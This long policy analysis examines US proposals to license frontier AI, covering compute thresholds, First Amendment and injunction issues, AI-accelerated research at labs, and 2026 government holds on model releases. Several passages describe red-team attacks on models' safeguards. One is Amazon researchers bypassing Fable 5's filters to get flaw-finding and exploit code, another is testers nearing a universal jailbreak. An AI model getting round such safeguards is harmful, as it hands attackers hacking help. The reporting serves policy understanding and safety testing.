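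Other companies may use more computation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, associated leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the bill's threshold. Sacks and McCandlish could both be right, since McCandlish spoke only for Anthropic and thinks its training is more efficient than its competitors'. Most laboratories keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the year's best models the bill would have covered.

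Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. That would bring GPT-4 back under the rule, along with every other model in the table above. Sacks objects that it could raise costs for smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, but limiting the rule to large developers would address much of that concern.

A different measure, pretraining loss, might stay relevant longer. It tracks how well a model predicts text after its main training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds it useful for forecasting a model's strength. But it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a legal threshold based on it would also have a large gap.

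### Would leading Chinese models cross the line?

Chinese models probably would not have been covered, at least through mid-2025. Among those on Epoch AI's list, GLM-4-Plus used the most training compute, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25.

The best-known Chinese open model of the period used far less. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token:

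6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek would have needed about 30 times as much computation to reach the bill's threshold.

The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Even so, a large Chinese company could probably run 25,000 advanced chips at 40 percent of full speed, which could reach 10^26 operations in about four months. But if Anthropic can advance the frontier with less computation, Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, have a strong reason to do the same.

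A model below the threshold can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The amount of computation used to train it is unknown, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered it. The framework could have covered it as a sophisticated model, but an American regulator would have struggled to make a Chinese company apply for a license.

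The bill might legally reach foreign developers. Its definition of commerce, taken from federal firearms law, includes trade between a US state and anywhere outside it, so offering a model for Americans to download could count. Collecting a fine in China would be harder, but the Department could test an open model without the developer's help, because anyone can download the weights.

### Are a model's weights protected speech?

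A developer that objected to either plan could have asked a court to block it under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights are speech. This matters because a law that restricts speech based on its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, requiring the law to further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression without restricting much more speech than necessary.

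The best argument for the government is that weights are closer to machine parts than to writing. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein make it in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that no person writes the weights or can read them, so the weights do not carry a message between people. They also argue that a chatbot's answers are not its developer's speech, since developers design it to say countless things they have never thought of or would disagree with. In their view, a safety law therefore restricts a model because of what it can do. They would apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and would uphold a testing rule even if no developer could yet build a model that passed.

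Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, offers the strongest reply. He compares a language model to an edited collection because its developers choose which texts go into it and how much each one counts. The Supreme Court has held that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. He argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because they can't read the data in a digital photograph either. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target a model's size, development or distribution. That would include the 2025 bill, which applies only to models whose training runs exceed a certain size.

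TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes one of the first judges to consider whether a language model's output is speech, who doubted that it is. The group argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive information from AI, whether or not the model has any rights. This argument could apply to any rule that keeps a finished model from the public.

The government's position seems stronger for testing models that stay on a company's servers, since neither senator proposed to control which opinions a model may express. It is weaker for open models, because publishing the weights looks more like publishing a document. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

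### Licenses as prior restraints

A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterward. In the 1990s, a mathematician named Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, the Department refused, and a federal district court then found the requirement to be an unconstitutional prior restraint. However, Mark and Scher point out that the appeals court distinguished code that people can read from code meant only for machines, and they think model weights resemble the second kind. The case also never produced a binding precedent.

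Even if weights are speech, a licensing law can survive with the right safeguards. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content, may not need these safeguards, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on content.

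The one-page framework contains none of the four safeguards, so Congress would have had to add them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for weights, in case courts decide that weights are speech.

The 2025 bill needs them less if a developer can comply just by cooperating. If the Department could hold back a release until it finished testing, the bill would need them as much as the framework does. Judges usually prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem, so they would have another reason to reject this stricter reading.

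### Did Congress give the agency enough power?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 to strike down a federal plan for shifting power generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine applies to approval rules for AI.

A company challenging a licensing requirement could argue that Congress had used a vague word such as "sophisticated" and left an agency to decide the future of a whole industry. The government's best answer is that Congress created the agency for this purpose. That should protect a basic licensing requirement, but not everything a regulator might add. If the law said only that companies need a license, a court might strike down a rule requiring approval for every training run. The Energy Department would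 run the same risk if it claimed that companies' duty to participate in testing let it reject their models.

Each rule would also have to be reasonable and well explained, or a court could set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Because a good test of an AI model can become obsolete within months, a regulator's evidence might be out of date by the time it had built a careful record, but it might lose in court if it hurried.

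### What a preliminary injunction would do

At least one frontier developer is willing to sue over AI laws. In July 2026, Techdirt reported that xAI had sued to block a Minnesota ban on apps that create fake nude images. xAI made Grok-3, the model that most clearly exceeds the bill's threshold.

A company in that position would probably seek a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the case continues. It would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. Courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as that kind of harm, so when the law took effect could depend on whether the court thought weights were likely to count as speech. A final judgment might take years. In Bernstein's case, the district court ruled in 1996 and the appeals court in 1999.

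In 2024 a single judge could still have issued an injunction suspending the licensing law for every developer in the country. In June 2025 the Supreme Court generally limited injunctions to protecting the parties who sue. If xAI had sued over the 2025 bill and won, it could have released its next model without joining the program, while OpenAI still had to take part. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to sue as well.

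If xAI had obtained an injunction on December 28, 2025, and an appeals court had lifted it a year later, the bill could not have delayed any of xAI's releases in 2026. The Department would still have had to open the program and send Congress its plan by September 24, because an injunction against the developers' duties would not cancel the Department's. But it would have had to write the plan using tests of other companies' models and whatever xAI chose to share.

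## Would either plan have delayed training?

The 2023 framework could have delayed training, most likely once per company, while the company waited for its first license. That wait could have lasted from zero to about ten months, depending on a transition rule that the senators never wrote. The 2025 bill could not have stopped a training run, and its indirect effects on training would probably have been small. It would also have left developers free to use unreleased models for AI research, and that use is probably the main reason Anthropic's models now improve faster than they used to.

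### Waiting for a license

The framework most naturally reads as licensing companies, so it could stop a developer's training only before the developer gets a license or after it loses one.

If Congress had enacted the framework on March 1, 2024, the oversight body might have opened a year later and issued its first licenses around the end of 2025. Banning unlicensed development from the day the body opened would have kept every developer from starting a covered run for about ten months, while letting applicants continue until they received a decision would have delayed none of them. Congress would probably have chosen something close to the second option, since the first would have imposed a pause, which Blumenthal had spoken against.

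A developer already at the frontier would have had the most to lose from a strict start date, because it would have been training a large model or about to begin. But it would also have had the lawyers and safety staff to file early. A newcomer might have waited longer, especially if the transition rule protected only companies already training large models.

After the first license, the company could have trained one model after another. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office includes no power to revoke licenses, so Congress would have had to add one. A developer that lost its license because its incident reporting had lapsed might have been training again within weeks, while one that lost it because its last model was dangerous might have had no clear way to regain it.

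Companies sometimes delay training even when no rule requires it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the pre-training (the main training run) of a recent model to allow for more security. A license requiring the same precautions would have added no delay, because Anthropic would have waited anyway.

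A requirement to get permission for each training run has the least support in the framework's wording, but it would have affected training the most. Suppose the regulator takes 60 days to decide, the limit in the original 1938 drug law, and a developer does three covered runs a year, one after another. The developer loses no time if it finalizes and files each design 60 days before the planned start, but if it files only 20 days before, it waits an extra 40 days for each run, or 120 days a year. Frontier developers would find early filing hard because they want to include the latest research in each design.

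Congress would also have had to define a training run. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. Developers do this after the main run and can continue for as long as it helps. The regulator would miss much of what makes a model capable if permission covered only the main run, but a leading developer might always have an application pending if each later stage needed its own permission.

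### A 145-day run under the 2025 bill

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so they reach the bill's threshold after:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes five times as long, about 145 days. The text of the bill from the U.S. Congress has these consequences along the way:

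| Point in the run | Operations so far | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and day 0 | None | Possibly join the program, if "taking steps to initiate a training run" is enough |
| Day 29 | 10^26 | Probably join, and supply materials on request |
| Day 145 | 5 × 10^26 | The same; it may start using the model internally |
| Release | 5 × 10^26, plus any later training | Comply with both duties before giving outsiders access |

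The developer does not need permission to start the run, continue past day 29 or finish. A company might argue that a system "was trained" only once training has ended, which would delay its duties until day 145. This question matters mainly for a company's first covered model, because a developer that already owns one has to participate anyway. However, the Department's power to request materials about the new model might still depend on when that model counts as a covered system.

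Refusing to cooperate would not stop the run either. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $4.8 million a day and about $700 million for the whole run. The minimum fine from day 29 to day 145 would be $116 million, or about a sixth of the total rental cost. Pausing the run to avoid the fine would cost more per day than paying it, unless a court set the fine well above the minimum. The developer would face greater pressure later, because it could not release the model while still refusing to cooperate.

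Requests for materials would also do little to slow training. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during a run so that they can restart after a failure, and they could send one of these copies to the Department. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under an hour. Sending the training data might take a day or more, and much longer if it included video.

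The legal work would take longer than the computing. Some data may belong to other companies, and a developer might have to renegotiate contracts before it could share the files. It could do most of this work during training. A cautious developer might settle the contracts before its first covered run. That could take a few weeks, but it would delay the start only if the chips were ready first. For later runs, the likely delay is close to zero. The Department would also have little reason to ask for the weights on day 29, because the model would be only a fifth of the way through training and tests would show little about the finished model.

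### Research with unreleased models

The bill's ban applies only to release, so once training ends, the developer can use the model to help build a stronger one. The model helps researchers write code, run experiments and find better training methods.

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It also held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the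 true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR also found no bottleneck holding back further progress.

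These numbers are more uncertain than they look. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion. Still, the evidence suggests a real acceleration, with AI as the most likely cause.

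The acceleration is harder to see from outside the AI companies. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. A regulator that examined models only when companies were ready to release them would also have found the acceleration harder to see.

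Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's overall capability depends on the computation used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally:

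rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × experimental computation)

With the same computation, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor, because the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

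OpenAI describes a similar change in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it said its agents finished 46 percent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures on agent use, and people there still choose the research priorities and decide when to scale up a model. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

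Holding back a release can even help the developer against its rivals. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a September 2026 post that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and that it let OpenAI move some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). The post shows how much a company can gain from a model while its competitors wait for access. But the plans were for products, so the post does not show that a training run began six months early.

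If a developer works at twice its former pace, it makes as much research progress during a 30-day hold on release as it used to make in 60 days. Some models may never be released. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use because the companies could not make them safe enough for the public. Some of them thought the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The 2025 bill's ban would not affect a model that stayed inside the company, although the Department could ask for information about it.

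Anthropic has warning thresholds for automated R&D, but neither plan does. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Under the framework, a license could have required a developer to report crossing such a threshold as part of its risk management. Under the 2025 bill, the Department might have learned of it by asking, but could not have ordered the company to slow down.

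Even if every run needed a license, part of the loop would continue. While a developer waited, its researchers could use existing models to improve their methods in smaller experiments. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year. After a 60-day wait, the 145-day run would take about 121 days to produce an equally capable model, which would arrive about 36 days late instead of 60. If methods improved at 2.5 times that rate, the model would be about a week late. These estimates assume that the developer could build every improvement into the new run before it started, so the true delay would probably be longer.

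### Staying under the threshold

A developer could avoid the 2025 bill by training with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the example, it would have to stop just before day 29. This would shorten the run instead of delaying it, but the model would be weaker.

If a company cuts a training run from 5 × 10^26 operations to 10^26, its methods must be five times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. That takes about a year and a half if efficiency triples every year, or about seven months at 2.5 times that rate. For a company competing at the frontier, either is a long delay to accept in order to avoid paperwork and a request for its weights.

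The incentive is stronger for runs just above the threshold. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut about a tenth of the run and lose little capability. This would matter most to smaller developers, and to any company that distrusted the Department's security enough to give up some capability.

There is little evidence that a legal threshold has held back the leading developers' training. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation, which suggests that better methods can account for much of a developer's progress. If those methods let a company reach the frontier while staying below the threshold anyway, it has no reason to change its plans because of the law.

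A company could also train a large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one to sell. If the computation used to train the large model did not count toward the small one's total, the small model could stay under the threshold and avoid the release ban. The company would still have to give the Department information about the large model, but no training would stop, and only the company's own researchers would have the stronger model.

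### Would lost revenue slow the next run?

Training is expensive, and revenue from customers pays for some of it. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue pays for more computation, which leads to better models and still more revenue. He finds that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A release rule that interrupted this cycle could slow training even if it contained no provisions on training.

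The effect of a short hold has a rough upper limit. If a 30-day hold stopped revenue growth completely, and growth then resumed at the eightfold rate, revenue would run 30 days behind its earlier path, leaving it about 16 percent lower. A training run that depended entirely on that revenue might start up to 30 days late.

The real effect would probably be much smaller. Customers would keep paying for the developer's older models during the hold, and large companies usually arrange for chips well in advance. They can also raise money from investors, as Anthropic did when it went public in November 2026. Mills describes another possibility, in which a company keeps its best model for internal use and sells business or science products that draw on it. Under the 2025 bill, selling only the model's output would probably not count as deployment, but letting customers use the model through a product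 probably would.

METR's findings also weaken the argument a little. If faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a small fall in spending might not undo it. But researchers still need computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, cutting experimental computation by 16 percent would slow improvement in methods by about 8 percent. The loss would be noticeable if a company's revenue stayed below its earlier path for a year, even if a single month made little difference.

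Long holds on releases would be more serious. At eightfold annual growth, a company whose revenue stayed flat for a year would have an eighth of the revenue it expected. Investors might also hesitate to fund the next model if they did not know when the company could sell the current one. An open-ended release review could therefore delay training even though the bill does not regulate training.

Developers also learn from released models, because customers find failures that testers missed and some of their conversations can become training examples. This probably matters least for mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer and the developer can produce new exercises without customers. It matters more for vague or unusual tasks, where people have to judge the result. METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, so its estimate is weak evidence of how well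 a company could improve its models without users. Staff and hired testers can provide some of the same information, but a few thousand people will not use a model in as many ways as the public does.

### What the permanent plan could lead to

The 2025 bill could have affected training most through its plan for permanent oversight, which includes recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI chips and cloud computing. The bill also calls for strategies that account for improvements in algorithms, so the Department could have recommended replacing the 10^26 threshold with a standard less likely to become outdated. MIRI expected that a permanent system would probably cover models still in development.

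Monitoring would make a licensing rule much easier to enforce, though it would not delay training by itself. At the speed assumed in the example, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). A company could hardly hide that much computing from an inspector with access to the data center's records. The inspector might also learn from those records how many chips the company was using to run unreleased models for its own research, which a rule on release would not cover.

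If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the Department's plan would have been due to Congress on September 24, 2026, twelve days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that fall, with Altman's support. The plan might have given Congress its own evidence to compare with the companies' warnings. METR had needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's data and to publish findings from it. The Department could have demanded information about how a covered model was trained, although a company might have disputed whether records of its researchers' productivity were "necessary to carry out the program".

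Congress would then have had 101 days to act before its term ended, with the president and the House speaker opposed to new restrictions. Suppose it had passed a licensing law on the last day and created a new body to run the system. If that body had taken as long to open as the US AI Safety Institute took to sign its first agreements, and had then spent 240 days making rules, it would not have been ready until about the end of June 2028. Licensing could have started sooner if Congress had used an existing agency or written the rules into the law. Even so, the plan could not realistically have delayed any training run in 2026. After that, it could have had any effect from none to a cap on the size of every new run, depending on what Congress did.

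## How long have actual government reviews held up AI releases?

In the summer of 2026, the US government kept two frontier models from the general public, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19. Only GPT-5.6's release was delayed, because Fable 5 had already been available for three days when the Commerce Department acted. Voluntary government tests in 2024 do not seem to have delayed any release. Outsiders have had little information for measuring delays since August 2026, because the White House has not published its review rules and told its main testing body in June to pause public reports.

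### The voluntary tests of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested two models before their release in late 2024. Anthropic released the first, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on October 22, and the institutes published their results on November 19. OpenAI released the second, the full version of o1, on December 5, and the results followed on December 18. The tests mainly covered the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

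Neither institute had legal power to demand access or hold back a model. They described the testing period only as limited, so its length in days is unclear. Neither company announced a postponement or waited for the results to be published.

The American agreements behind those tests still exist in revised form. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the institute's successor, added Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring new models to be cleared before release.

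### The executive order of June 2

According to Just Security, a draft order on AI testing would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, but President Trump pulled it in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

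Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days and to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

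The 30 days end with the release to those partners, not the public launch. A developer that hands over its model early enough need not delay the partner release, but the order does not limit the time between that release and the public launch. GPT-5.6 was delayed during that period.

The shorter window matters because developers now replace their models quickly. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, came out 84 days after Fable 5.

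Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The companies welcomed the order. Lawfare quotes Sam Altman as saying it "gets the balance right" and reports that OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which went only to cybersecurity partners, had some of those filters removed.

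Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and private groups helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the British institute had made progress toward one in "a brief initial testing window".

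Reports differ on whether American officials objected before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites an account in The Information that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both could be true if different officials were involved, or if the request to pause came after the launch.

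At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export control law, which can treat showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

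A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls. If they build these controls, a similar order might cut off far fewer people.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. The government has not published its technical argument, so only Anthropic's account is public. Officials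 were also concerned that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, but his letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a two-week standoff, which fits Mythos 5's 14 days, but Fable 5 was offline for 19. Some foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on June 30.

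Anthropic used part of that time to train a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the government's objection led to more refusals for users as well as a delay.

The government may also have wanted time to strengthen its own defenses. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the national security agencies had hardened their systems. Some of the 19 days may therefore have been unrelated to testing Fable 5.

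The order also restricted at least some internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. They could not legally use Mythos 5 again until Lutnick's letter of June 26. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or whether it slowed their research. The company could presumably have let its American staff keep using the model.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

Before GPT-5.6's launch, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

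OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26, the day Altman said it had planned to launch openly. About 20 partners got access at first, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving them "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people defending computer systems.

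CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On July 7, 11 days after the preview began, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been cleared for a wide release. Some later accounts say 12 days because the story is dated July 8. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, so the delay was 13 days.

This is the best measurement available, because OpenAI stated its intended date and the public release followed a known request, but it is imperfect. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on June 12, so they had been in contact for at least 27 days by July 9. The measured delay covers less than half of that time. Without the earlier talks, OpenAI might have chosen a date before June 26, or the government might have needed longer afterward.

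OpenAI also made use of the delay. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the wide launch. The company had already run automated attacks of the same kind, using computing equivalent to 700,000 hours on an older NVIDIA chip. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether they justified the 13-day delay.

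Some outsiders could use GPT-5.6 before its launch. The chief executive of one software company wrote on launch day that he had been testing the model for months.

### The secret framework and later releases

The White House said agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on August 4. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. On September 10, CBS News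 reported that the framework was still unpublished.

So a company outside the process cannot look up how long a review lasts or what it involves. The test results are also hard to find. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes.

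Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Limits on sharing could affect release dates. Before Fable 5's launch, American and British testers both had access during the same few weeks. If US agencies insisted on testing first, two 14-day tests would take 28 days instead of 14, and a developer that wanted both would have to finish its model earlier or launch later.

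Several frontier models have come out since August. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic has since released *Claude Fable 5.2* to individuals and businesses. There is no public evidence that a government review changed the release dates of these models or of Google's Gemini 4.

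OpenAI itself slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was its first model to reach that level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, with wider access to follow "in the coming days". The release came exactly 30 days after the White House briefing, which is the longest review the order allows, but the timing may be a coincidence.

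The lack of reported delays is weak evidence that reviews have become painless, since developers may now be planning their launches around them.

### What the waits measure

| Model and first release | Basis for government action | Focus of testing | Effect on access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated), October 22, 2024 | Voluntary agreements | Biology, hacking, software skills | None known | No known delay |
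| o1, December 5, 2024 | Voluntary agreements | Biology, hacking, software skills | None known | No known delay |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Export controls, from June 12 | Safeguards against hacking | Offline for all customers until July 1 | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | Export controls, from June 12 | Safeguards against hacking | Offline for all partners; more than 100 US institutions approved on June 26 | 14 days for those institutions |
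| GPT-5.6, June 26, 2026 | White House request | Security, especially hacking | About 20 partners at first; public access on July 9 | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Unpublished framework, if any | Not public | None known | No known delay |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Unpublished framework, if any | OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability | Limited organizations first | Company's own delay; length not public |

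Averaging the 13 and 19 days would be a mistake because they measure different things. GPT-5.6's figure is an added delay as defined earlier, the time between the planned and actual public release. By that measure, Fable 5's delay is zero, because Anthropic released it when it wanted to. Its customers instead lost a product they had started to use, which can be worse than waiting for one, because a business that has rebuilt its software around a model has to switch back immediately.

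Neither episode stopped all use of a model. GPT-5.6's partners could use it throughout, and both developers could keep using their own models for research, although Anthropic's foreign staff could not.

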